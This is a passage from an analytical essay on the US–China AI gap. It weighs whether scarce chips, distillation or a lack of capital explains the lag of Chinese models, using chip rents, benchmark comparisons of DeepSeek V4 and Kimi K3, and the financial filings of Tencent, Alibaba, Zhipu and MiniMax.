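Labs often rent chips, and the evidence of a premium on rents is weaker. The highest Chinese rent The Standard reported in April was 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract. If that was for a whole server, it was about $4.65 per chip-hour. A B300 abroad cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). Even if B300 rents had risen by 28% since the spring, as B200 rents did, the foreign rate in April would have been about $6. Chinese renters therefore seem to have paid no premium. Perhaps owners who had bought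 at 4 million yuan were content with a rent that covered the purchase price in under two years.

In a later deal, according to financing documents seen by Bloomberg, Moonshot rented 32 B300 servers in western China for 432 million yuan, or about $2 million each. Bloomberg put that at roughly 350% above the American rate. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) adds that a drone distributor owned the servers and had bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. Moonshot disputes the documents and denies doing business with the owner.

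Stan's account doesn't give the length of the lease, which determines the premium over the foreign rate. The rent is about $253,000 per chip. Over one year that would be $28.90 an hour, nearly four times the foreign rate at the end of October. Over three years it would be $9.60, a premium of about 25%, and over five years $5.80, which is below the foreign rate. Bloomberg's figure fits a lease of about a year. But 13.5 million yuan would be a strangely high price for one year's use of a server that cost about 8 million yuan to buy in June. Either the lease was longer and the premium smaller, or Moonshot was paying heavily to keep banned hardware off its books. The Standard's sources say many Chinese companies fear American sanctions if they own such chips.

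The deal is also small, covering 256 chips, or about 0.2% of the 130,000 B300-equivalents that IFP estimates the top Chinese developers have on average. A lab that can get a few hundred chips may still be unable to get 50,000 at any price.

### Whose money sets the price?

The premium depends on what the richest buyers will pay. If large technology companies bid B300s up to twice the American price, chip supply is limiting them, but a start-up bidding against them may run out of money first. The Standard reports that the price rise had already made purchases too expensive for some companies.

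A budget of $100 million buys about 180 servers at the American price of $550,000, 100 at the Chinese price in April, and 29 at the highest price quoted in November. A Chinese lab with that budget would have seemed short of money in November, but mainly because chips were scarce. More money would help the lab, but if the number of chips in China stayed the same, it would be taking them from other Chinese buyers, and the country as a whole would still be limited by chips.

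Events after the American rule of November 2026 on renting chips abroad support this. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers offered thousands of B300s they had intended for data centres serving Chinese customers. Rents abroad fell by 7% from the end of October, to $7.19 an hour, while dealers in Shenzhen quoted their highest prices yet. If Chinese companies had been unable to afford to rent the chips, excluding them would not have released so many. However, the fall in rents is small and covers less than a month.

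### Cheap chips and idle data centres

Chips used to be cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. In 2024 a server with eight A100s rented for about $6 an hour in China and $10 in the United States, according to GZERO Media, even though the A100 was already under export controls. This is hard to reconcile with the compute explanation, because the lag on the ECI reached its longest, 14 months, in May of that year. The low rents suggest that too few Chinese developers had the money or knowledge to make good use of such chips. But a single rented server can't replace thousands of linked chips, so a lab could have found plenty of servers to rent and still lacked enough linked chips.

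Reports of idle data centres are consistent with this. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review described many of China's new AI data centres as largely unused, citing estimates in the Chinese press that up to 80% of the new capacity was idle. Any usable Nvidia chips among them had probably been sold or rented by June 2026, when even A100 servers were selling for three times their earlier price. Capacity that stayed idle after that more likely consists of domestic chips that developers find hard to program, or of clusters too small or too remote to be useful.

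Idle chips therefore count against the compute explanation only if a leading lab could have used them. Several thousand linked B300s sitting unused in 2026 would be hard to reconcile with that explanation, but unused older domestic chips would be easier to explain. However, Zhipu's reliance on domestic clusters and DeepSeek's hopes for the Ascend 950 suggest that at least the better Chinese chips are good enough for serving customers.

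## Performance on the hardest and most compute-hungry tasks

A chip shortage should also affect what Chinese models can do, and more on some tasks than on others. The average lag, which Epoch AI puts at about seven months on the ECI since 2023, doesn't show this variation. A developer seven months behind on every test would have the same average lag as one that was level on half the tests and 14 months behind on the rest, but probably for different reasons.

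### Long tasks and unfamiliar tests

If the compute explanation is right, the gap should be widest on tasks that need a larger model, longer thinking, or reinforcement learning on work that takes hours.

If the distillation explanation is right, Chinese models should do best on the kinds of question whose answers their developers copied, which probably include the kinds in well-known public tests. They should do worse on held-out tests, which no developer can train for. Many held-out tests are also long and difficult, so a poor result on one may fit both explanations:

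| | Short tasks | Tasks needing long thought or hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar public tests | Small gap on both explanations | Wide gap on compute, small on distillation |
| Held-out tests | Small gap on compute, wide on distillation | Wide gap on both explanations |

Only two of the four cells can separate the explanations: long tasks from familiar public tests, and short tasks from held-out ones.

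The talent explanation predicts a fairly even gap across tasks, since better researchers should help with everything. The diffusion explanation predicts a gap concentrated in the newest skills. The capital explanation predicts nearly the same pattern as the compute explanation, so test scores can't distinguish them.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4

In May, the US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), published results for DeepSeek's V4-Pro on nine tests covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two were held out. In PortBench, which CAISI built, a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language and is scored by the share of hidden checks the new program passes. The other, ARC-AGI-2, consists of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. CAISI used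 its "semi-private" set, which the foundation doesn't publish but a few outside companies may have seen.

CAISI ran V4-Pro on cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science test to check that the model was working properly. It also gave every model the same token allowance on agent tasks.

CAISI calculated the lag with a simpler method similar to the ECI's, which estimates a difficulty for each task but no separate slopes. It covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks, using a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a day earlier, scored 1,260. V4-Pro's odds of solving a given task were therefore about a fourteenth of GPT-5.5's. Its performance was closest to that of GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. Lines fitted to each country's best models also put the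 Chinese models about eight months behind.

DeepSeek's own results suggest a lag of only two months. CAISI committed to its set of tests in advance, so it could not have picked tests because V4-Pro did badly on them. But its decision to weight the five fields equally is debatable, because the single test of abstract reasoning, where V4-Pro was far behind, counted as much as all the mathematics tests combined, where V4-Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5.

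A developer in the online discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* said the results could mean either that DeepSeek had tuned V4-Pro for public tests or that CAISI, a US government body, had found that US models do best on tests only it can run. The developer added that an evaluator can bias the results just by overlooking bugs that affect certain models. CAISI has an interest in the outcome, since its parent agency, NIST, describes it as key to "efforts to secure and advance American leadership in AI".

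Some of CAISI's results make deliberate bias less likely. It found that V4-Pro beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 scores for American models were also about six points below the official ones, according to a reader's comment on *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark. Part of that difference comes from a different way of averaging. But nobody outside CAISI can check PortBench, so a neutral laboratory would have to run it to answer the objection fully.

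### One pair of models, converted to months

V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 are good models to compare because they came out a day apart and CAISI tested both. Converting the gap between their scores into months requires knowing how fast American scores rise on each test. Opus 4.6 came out 77 days, or 2.53 months, before GPT-5.5, so the difference between those two models' scores gives a rough pace.

On PortBench, GPT-5.5 scored 78%. If we treat the score as a probability, that is odds of 3.55 to 1. Opus 4.6 scored 60%, or 1.5 to 1, so the American odds rose 2.36-fold in 2.53 months. V4-Pro's 44% is odds of 0.79 to 1, which is 4.51 times lower than GPT-5.5's. At the American pace, closing that gap takes

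2.53 × ln(4.51) / ln(2.36) ≈ 4.4 months.

The same calculation for other tests gives:

| Test | Type | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | V4-Pro | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (school mathematics) | Easy, public | 95% | 96% | 96% | 0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | Hard, public | 91% | 96% | 90% | 2.9 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (security puzzles) | Hard, public | 46% | 71% | 32% | 4.0 |
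| PortBench | Held-out | 60% | 78% | 44% | 4.4 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Semi-private | 63% | 79% | 46% | 4.7 |

These lags are all shorter than CAISI's eight months because American scores rose unusually fast between February and April. The same calculation gives a lag of 4.5 months for CAISI's overall scores. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the number of months in any one row.

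The lag of zero on school mathematics means little, because when every model scores about 95%, there is almost no room for a gap, whatever its cause. Older American models may also have scored 96%, in which case the true lag on this test is longer than zero.

V4-Pro does worse on PortBench than on GPQA, as the distillation explanation predicts, since its developer cannot have seen PortBench's questions. But PortBench also requires much longer work, so the compute explanation predicts the same result. CTF-Archive-Diamond is more useful for telling the two apart, because its tasks are public and V4-Pro is still four months behind. That favours the compute explanation, provided DeepSeek knew the test well enough to train for it. DeepSeek didn't report a score on it, so it may never have tried to train for it. CAISI also estimated V4-Pro's score on this test from only some of the tasks.

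By contrast, the long lag on ARC-AGI-2 favours distillation as the explanation, because the puzzles are short and V4-Pro had probably not seen them. However, models may need to reason at length to solve them, which would weaken this evidence.

This method of estimating the lag is unreliable when American scores barely change. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software repair, the American models Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 scored 79% and 81%, and the Chinese model V4-Pro scored 74%, which gives an estimated lag of eight months. But the two-point difference between the American models is within the margin of error, so American models could be improving several times faster, which would make the lag correspondingly shorter.

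*How far behind are open models?* covers 17 tests, nine public and eight private, so it doesn't rely on one pair. For most tests, it sets thresholds five percentage points apart and counts the months between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. From about 110 crossings, it estimates that open models are four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Including only Chinese open models makes little difference for the period since July 2024.

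This is the best evidence that Chinese models look stronger on familiar tests. It is weaker evidence about why, because the private tests include some of the longest and hardest tasks, while the public ones include old tests of school mathematics and general knowledge. The gap was widest on reasoning tests, but all of those were private, so the analysis can't separate the effect of the subject from the effect of keeping the tests private.

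### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of 338 original problems that typically take a specialist several hours. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), 326 of them are private, so memorised answers shouldn't help. The 43 hardest make up Tier 4. A model may run programs and use up to a million tokens on each problem, but must submit an answer once it reaches 660,000. This limit is high enough that long reasoning helps.

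American models have improved quickly on Tier 4. In late 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 mathematics problems then in use, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. By July 2026, some models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored close to 90%, while Kimi K3 scored 39%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. Tier 4 has 41 private problems, so the best American models solved about 37 and Kimi K3 about 16. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance alone.

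Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems in June, between the two sets of results, so the two sets are not strictly comparable. Models tested since then can be compared with one another. scaling01 notes that Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Kimi K3's lag on FrontierMath was therefore more than seven months, compared with four to six on the ECI.

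OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems, including 28 of the 48 in Tier 4 as of late 2025. This could have inflated its models' scores. But only OpenAI has this access, and Anthropic's models also score close to 90%, so the access can't explain most of the US–China gap. Epoch AI could check for inflation by publishing separate scores for the problems OpenAI hasn't seen.

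The result fits the compute and distillation explanations about equally well, because the problems are both private and demanding. It counts against a talent explanation in which Chinese models are equally far behind at everything.

### Tasks that take hours

The best-known measure of performance on long tasks is the time horizon calculated by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. METR found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about level with American models from late 2024. The ECI shows a similar gap, so at that point there was no sign of an extra lag on long tasks.

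According to another comment on *How far behind are open models?*, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 58 minutes, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That model was then 8.4 months old. On the ECI, Epoch AI (2026) places Kimi K2 Thinking between two American models that were then 6.7 and 7.2 months old. The lag was longer on long tasks than on the ECI, as the compute explanation predicts, but only by a month or two.

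More recent models are harder to compare this way. Kimi K2 Thinking is the last Chinese model listed in the updates to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which also warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

A Chinese model might make up for a shorter horizon by trying again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

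1 − (1 − p)^n.

Using METR's older data, the blogger louismegatron calculated that two attempts bring Chinese models to about the level of the best American ones and still cost less. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, and often they aren't. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on a third of tasks of about two hours, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, it solves 50% of all the tasks with one attempt at each and 58% with two. The calculation would give 75% for two attempts, because it treats every task as having a 50% chance of success. Someone also has to recognise which attempt worked.

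Two tests of Kimi K3 from July 2026 gave conflicting results on long tasks. The first, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) by the British and American government testing bodies, used a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. With a limit of 100 million tokens, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two most capable American models completed it in six and seven out of ten.

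The second test, AA-Briefcase, is also private and covers office work such as preparing spreadsheets and presentations from thousands of files. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Kimi K3 a rating of 1,543, second only to the 1,574 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which was five weeks older. Under the standard Elo formula from chess, a 31-point lead means Fable 5 would win 54% of comparisons between the two.

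This result fits neither explanation well. The compute explanation predicts a wide gap because office tasks are long, and the distillation explanation predicts one because the questions are private. Supporters of the compute explanation can argue that Kimi K3 took nearly an hour per task and so made up for weaker training by using more compute during the test. Supporters of the distillation explanation can argue that a developer can copy a model's general approach to office work without having seen these particular files. Both arguments are plausible, but neither side predicted the result.

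### Where Kimi K3 is strongest

Kimi K3's other strengths are clues to the cause of the lag. Besides leading in web-page design, it matched Fable 5 at writing efficient code for AI chips, according to scaling01. Artificial Analysis reported at launch that it also came first on a test of automating office software and beat Claude Opus 4.8 on another test of professional work.

Many of these skills are new. scaling01 dates the rise of capable agents to Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025. If slow diffusion of methods were the main cause of the lag, Kimi K3 should have been weakest at agent work and closer to American models in mathematics, where reasoning models had been strong for longer. The opposite happened. A supporter of the diffusion explanation could say that the best methods for research mathematics are newer still, but would need to identify them.

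Moonshot probably concentrated on certain skills. Kimi K3 rated 727 points higher on AA-Briefcase than Kimi K2.6, which was released less than three months earlier. General progress would produce a much smaller jump. Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published at launch, 24 tested vision or agent tasks, and none was a serious test of advanced mathematics. Moonshot acknowledged in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3*, that the model trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

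A developer with few chips has good reason to specialise, because it lacks the compute for large reinforcement learning runs in every field. A developer with little money has the same reason, and would choose the skills customers pay for. Distillation would also produce an uneven model, strong in areas where there were many outputs to copy. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for the model's weak security results. An uneven profile is therefore more useful as evidence against the talent and diffusion explanations than for choosing among chips, money and distillation.

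### Tuning, hosting and thinking time

Weak results on held-out tests do not show that a developer distilled an American model, because the developer may instead have tuned its own model for public tests using its own data. American developers also tune for public tests. SPAR, an AI safety research programme, compared 194 developer-published scores with independent measurements. Developers tended to overstate their results, but the data did not support the idea that Chinese labs were uniquely untrustworthy.

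CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the same pattern in a second case. Zhipu described its model's coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench and Opus 4.8 scored 61%, but both scored about 91% on GPQA Diamond. Since DeepSeek and Zhipu both show a larger gap on PortBench, the cause is probably something Chinese labs have in common, but that could be tuning, distillation or a shortage of chips for training on long tasks.

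The way evaluators run a model also affects its score. To avoid sending private questions to a Chinese company, they often run its models on another firm's servers, where a faulty installation can lower the scores. American companies run their closed models on their own servers, so they receive the questions whenever someone tests those models. *How far behind are open models?* warns that both effects could exaggerate the gap on private tests. CAISI avoids the first problem by running Chinese open-weight models itself. Even small choices can change the results. GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower in mathematics without a prompt that Zhipu had supplied.

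Thinking time has the opposite effect, because it can make a Chinese model look closer than it is. According to thezvi, all of Kimi K3's benchmark scores were at maximum effort, typically with many more tokens than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol used on similar tests. An equal token limit, such as FrontierMath's, doesn't remove the difference. If one model stops after 100,000 tokens and another uses 600,000, both may be within the limit, but the second has used six times as many tokens. Each of those tokens may also cost more if the second model is larger.

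### Comparing models at equal thinking budgets

Open weights allow a fairer test because the tester can control how many reasoning tokens the model generates. At 2 operations per active parameter per token, V4-Pro needs about 10^16 operations for 100,000 tokens, not counting attention, which adds more as the text gets longer. Kimi K3 has about twice as many active parameters and would reach the same total after 47,000 tokens. The same token budget would therefore give Kimi K3 about twice as much compute.

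A tester could set compute budgets equivalent to, for example, 10,000, 30,000, 100,000 and 300,000 V4-Pro tokens. At each limit, the model would have to stop thinking and answer. The tester would run every question several times and plot the average score against compute. The horizontal distance between two models' curves would show how much more compute one needs to match the other's score.

Abrupt stops put a model trained to think at length at an unfair disadvantage, so the tester should also try any built-in effort settings. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, Kimi K3 launched with only its maximum setting, though Moonshot promised low and high ones.

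The comparison would work best against American open-weight models such as gpt-oss, whose active parameter counts are public. For closed models, a tester can count the tokens the company bills for but doesn't know how much compute each one takes. The tester could compare scores at equal price instead, but prices reflect profit margins and discounts as well as compute.

The questions should include both short and long tasks, half from familiar public tests and half held out. If a Chinese model matched an American one at small thinking budgets but gained less from larger ones, even on familiar tasks, the most likely weakness would be too little reinforcement learning on long problems. That would support compute or capital as the explanation. If it fell behind only on held-out tasks, and by a similar amount at every budget, tuning to the public tests or distillation would be more likely.

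## Spending and financing

Company accounts might distinguish a shortage of chips from a shortage of money, which test scores can't do. The accounts record what a company spent, how much cash it had left and sometimes why it didn't spend more.

### What China spends and earns

The fullest study of China's AI spending and financing is *Examining China's AI Financing*, which the American research firm Rhodium Group published in September 2026. It samples 13 companies: Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which run large cloud-computing businesses; Huawei and three state telecom companies; the developers Zhipu and MiniMax; and four data-centre operators. Rhodium expects their capital expenditure (capex, or spending on lasting assets such as servers and buildings) on AI infrastructure to rise by 103% in 2026, to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), and to pass 1.2 trillion yuan in 2027. It estimates American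 data-centre investment at around $800 billion in 2026, which makes the Chinese build-out 15% to 20% as large.

Rhodium describes all 13 companies in its sample as publicly listed, although Huawei isn't. The sample also omits ByteDance, which owns TikTok and the chatbot Doubao, even though Rhodium names it as the largest contributor to this year's growth. Despite these oddities, the total still looks sound, because the rating agency Moody's arrived at nearly the same one. Moody's expects leading Chinese technology companies to spend about $140 billion in 2026 and six American ones more than $785 billion, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*.

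American data-centre investment was about ten times China's in 2025, according to an earlier Rhodium estimate reported in *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026) by BOFIT, a Bank of Finland institute. If the two estimates are comparable, the spending gap shrank from about tenfold to about sixfold in a year. The gap in chips may have shrunk less, because Chinese buyers also paid more for each chip.

China trails the US further in AI revenue than in spending. Rhodium estimates the annual recurring revenue of all Chinese AI models (current subscription and usage income scaled up to a year) at about $10.7 billion. Huxiu's *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账，发现了一些有意思的洞见……* (2026; roughly, "An American think tank does the sums for Chinese AI") lists about $4 billion for ByteDance, $2.4 billion for Alibaba, $1 billion for Moonshot, $0.8 billion for MiniMax and $0.5 billion for DeepSeek, compared with $40 billion for OpenAI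 and $65 billion for Anthropic.

The revenue of Chinese labs therefore covers less than 8% of the year's capex. The US figure, counting only OpenAI and Anthropic, is 105 / 800, or 13%. That is higher, but it is little evidence that only the US build-out pays for itself. The Chinese ratio also leaves out other income from the same chips. Alibaba's AI cloud and compute services alone brought in nearly 61 billion yuan ($9 billion) between July and September, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan Ho-him, 2026).

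### The case that money will matter more

Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium study, told the New York Times that financing constraints "will be probably more decisive" than chip controls in the long run (Stan 2026, *China's AI financing gap*).

According to the study, large Chinese companies pay for AI mainly out of profits from shopping, advertising and entertainment, and Chinese households are spending cautiously. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu (the money left after running costs and investment) fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. Independent labs have few assets to borrow against, so they depend on investors' willingness to buy shares. The STAR 50 index of Chinese technology companies fell 43% between late July and November.

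The Chinese state is unlikely to fill the gap. Government funds have supplied 47% of equity investment in AI chips and servers since 2023, according to Huxiu, but the money for models comes mostly from private investors, and Rhodium expects that to continue. The government's national data-centre plan amounts to about $60 billion a year. Trivium China (2026), a policy consultancy, compares this with $760 billion of capital spending by the largest American cloud companies in 2026.

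These problems will remain even if Chinese factories eventually make enough good chips, which is presumably what Wright means by the long run. But Rhodium Group's own later work, *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December, shows how much depends on chips until then. It estimates that strict enforcement of American controls would double the compute gap in 2027, from sixfold to twelvefold. By 2030 the gap would be seventeenfold if Chinese chip production grows slowly and fivefold if it grows quickly. Wright's claim could therefore be true of the 2030s but explain little of the lag in 2026.

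Cytera (2026) argues in *The AI Financial Fault Line* that China's approach to financing AI may withstand a downturn better than the American one. American cloud companies have turned to the bond market and borrowed more than Chinese ones.

### What the Hong Kong filings disclose

Zhipu and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and now have to publish accounts. Their results for 2025 come from JBizNews' *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze* and Global Neighbours, and the margins from Huxiu:

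| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | 724 million yuan ($105 million) | $79 million |
| Growth on 2024 | 132% | 159% |
| Adjusted loss, 2025 | 3.18 billion yuan ($460 million) | $250 million |
| Gross margin, 2025 | 41% | 25% |
| Gross margin, first half of 2026 | 26% | 18% |

Adding revenue to losses suggests that the two companies spent roughly $900 million in total in 2025, including salaries and marketing. Epoch AI found that their compute spending was less than a tenth of Anthropic's.

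Both companies spend more on experiments than on final training runs, so a lab short of money cannot solve its problem with one cheap, well-planned training run. Most of its spending goes toward finding out what to train. It can reduce that spending by copying, so if Chinese labs came to depend more on the outputs of American models or on published recipes, the share of their compute used for experiments should fall. Successive years of accounts could show such a fall if the companies kept the same categories.

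Revenue, losses and margins don't show how many chips a lab uses, what it pays per chip-hour, or how many more chips it tried to get. The fall in Zhipu's gross margin, for example, could have come from higher chip rents, price competition from rivals, or serving more customers at a discount.

The larger problem is that some important companies don't file public financial reports. DeepSeek and Moonshot are private. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) notes that the biggest tenant of Chinese data centres publishes no American-style annual report and that several of the largest landlords have never been listed on a stock exchange. Published estimates of the country's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15.

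### Short of chips or short of money?

The two shortages should leave different traces in a company's accounts:

| | Short of chips | Short of money |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Partly unspent | Fully spent |
| Reason given for low spending | Supply | Cost or cash |
| Cash and debt | Cash builds up | Cash runs down; company borrows or sells shares |
| Chip prices rise | Company pays | Company buys fewer chips |
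| Supply improves | Spending jumps | Spending hardly changes |

Tencent's spending in 2025 closely fits the first column. Its capex fell during the year because it had trouble getting AI chips, according to Rhodium. In the third quarter its capex was only 13.0 billion yuan, and it ended September with 102.4 billion yuan more in cash than it owed. Alibaba, which also had money but designs its own chips and had better access to data centres abroad, increased its investment from 86 billion to 126 billion yuan in the year to March 2026.

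Other Chinese companies were holding back too. The big Chinese cloud companies spent 50% of their operating cash flow on capex in the third quarter of 2025, compared with 71% at their American counterparts, according to UBS Securities figures in Yicai Global's *China’s Tech Giants Keep AI Spending in Check, Making Bubble Unlikely*. Caution about a possible bubble could also explain the lower share, so this is weaker evidence than the evidence from Tencent.

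Then chips became easier to get, which Rhodium attributes to rising domestic supply and better access to Nvidia's H200. Tencent's results announcement for the third quarter of 2026 shows capex of 81.4 billion yuan, more than six times the figure a year earlier, and a shift from net cash to net debt of 13.7 billion yuan. Tencent could not have increased its spending this much if it had been short of money.

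By late 2026, though, Tencent matched the second column. Its third-quarter free cash flow was minus 69.1 billion yuan, mainly because of advance payments for compute. Without them, it would have been plus 16.9 billion, according to 韦 (2026), in *腾讯三季度资本开支升至814亿元，大额算力预付款拖累自由现金流* ("Tencent's third-quarter capex rises to 81.4 billion yuan as large compute prepayments drag on free cash flow"). The advance payments therefore came to 86 billion yuan. Buyers pay this far ahead when they worry that someone else will get the goods, so Tencent's negative cash flow may be a sign that chips are scarce.

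Negative cash flow is also a poor test because a company that can borrow may still be able to afford to train models. The free cash flow of five large American companies fell from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026, and they raised $163 billion of net debt in those six months. No one takes this as evidence that Microsoft lacks the money to train a model. A company's borrowing terms are more informative. Tencent's long-term yuan loans carried a median interest rate of 2.8% in 2025, according to Huxiu. Interest rates are generally low in China, but lenders would have charged more if they had doubted that Tencent could repay them.

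Alibaba is a more mixed case. According to Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*, its capex rose 75% to 67.7 billion yuan in the April–June quarter while its net profit fell 75%, and it later raised about $10.2 billion by selling new shares. A company with plenty of spare money wouldn't normally need to sell shares. A price war in online shopping had also cut into the profits that pay for Alibaba's AI. But capex fell to 50.5 billion yuan in the following quarter, which could simply reflect delivery dates, and Chan Ho-him describes Alibaba as still having a strong cash buffer.

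Of the three, Baidu is the most likely to be short of money. Its revenue fell 4% in the second quarter, and its net profit was 2.3 billion yuan, less than a twentieth of Tencent's capex for the same three months. Confirming this would require knowing whether Baidu turned down chips it could have bought.

Events at the end of the year again suggest that access to chips is the constraint for the largest companies. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic alternatives because of new American restrictions, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *US Curbs Push Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance From Nvidia To Local Chips* (2026). They had set the money aside but could not spend it as planned. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the company's next model would take longer to train, as Ganglani (2026) reports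 in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*. Lau has an interest in blaming Washington for any delay, but that interest explains the redirected budgets less well.

### The start-ups' year of plenty

Independent labs were short of money in 2025. Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot together raised 9 billion yuan (about $1.3 billion) from private investors that year. In the first eight months of 2026 they raised about 20 times as much, 179 billion yuan including share sales.

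If money had been the only limit, this much new funding should soon have shortened the lag. The chip premium rose steeply in the same months, which suggests that some of the new money went toward higher prices for a limited supply of chips, although the crackdown on smuggling also raised prices. It may also be too early to see an effect on the lag, since a lab that raised money in the summer may not release the resulting model until 2027. American labs have been raising money too, so the lag might stay the same even if the money helped.

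DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, seems to favor the capital explanation. He told investors, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models available right now," according to a leaked transcript quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026). But a founder talking to investors has an obvious reason to stress the need for money, and DeepSeek has raised more than $20 billion.

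DeepSeek could buy far more chips with that sum at American prices than at Chinese ones. At the April American price of $550,000 for a server with eight B300s, $20 billion would pay for about 290,000 chips, more than twice the average that IFP estimates for the leading Chinese developers. At the price of nearly $3 million on a Chinese second-hand site, it would pay for about 53,000. Nobody could really buy that many on the grey market, and these estimates leave out the cost of buildings, networks and salaries. But the price difference means that much of what Liang describes as a lack of money may be an effect of scarce chips. Liang also said that DeepSeek would need four Huawei 950 chips to match one Nvidia GB300, so its domestic alternative is expensive too unless Huawei's chips are very cheap.

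### When a chip shortage looks like poverty

A lab that turns customers away because it has too few chips earns less, as Zhipu must have done when it capped its coding subscriptions. The lab's accounts then show low revenue and a large loss, and investors become wary. An analyst who saw only the accounts would blame a shortage of capital, although the shortage of chips came first.

Tencent provides evidence that the first step happens. Its cloud revenue grew 35% in the third quarter of 2026, and the company attributed the faster growth partly to allocating more compute to renting out chips and selling access to models, services that customers wanted before the chips were available.

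Expensive compute can lower revenue too. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 Flash in August and halved its prices for two weeks to attract users to its own servers. By November about 20 other providers were charging less than Zhipu for the same model. With a gross margin of 26%, Zhipu had little room to match them. Its open release also contributed, since other providers couldn't have hosted a closed model. But DeepSeek reportedly earns a gross margin of 83% on paid access to its models, so high chip costs can't be keeping margins low at every Chinese lab.

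OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about ten times as much as all Chinese models, and the top American developers have about ten times as many chips as the top Chinese ones. Revenue per chip is therefore roughly the same in both countries. That could be because each lab sells whatever its chips can produce, or because each lab buys as many chips as its revenue can pay for, so the comparison can't tell these explanations apart. The match is also uncertain because the estimated chip ratio ranges from 6 to 18, and the revenue and chip figures cover different sets of companies.

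Timing is better evidence of whether money or chips ran short first. Venture investment in Chinese AI fell from $23.3 billion in 2021 to $12.1 billion in 2022, according to PitchBook's *Where Capital Is Flowing in China’s AI Market* (2026). The American chip controls began only in October 2022, so they can't have caused most of that fall. Funding was still only $10.5 billion in 2025, and by then the controls may well have been discouraging investors.

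### Heavy use, little payment

Revenue may also be low because Chinese users won't pay, however many chips the labs have. Doubao has more than 200 million daily users and processed over 180 trillion tokens a day in June, but according to Huxiu the app brings in less than 1 million yuan a day, mostly from shopping commissions. That is at most about $54 million a year, or little more than 1% of ByteDance's model revenue. Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese video app, has about four times as many users and is thought to earn over 1 billion yuan a day from advertising.

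Businesses pay little as well. A standard task on most leading Chinese models costs between $0.04 and $0.50, compared with $2 to $4 on the best Claude models. Alibaba's cloud business had an operating margin of about 10% in the first half of 2026, while Amazon's and Google's had margins of 39% and 34%. Chinese software companies had trouble charging customers long before the chip restrictions.

If this is the main reason for low revenue, the lack of capital has a cause unrelated to export controls, and selling China more chips would do little to remove it. Free use also makes the chip shortage worse. Chips serving free Doubao users are unavailable for training, so part of ByteDance's shortage results from its commercial strategy.

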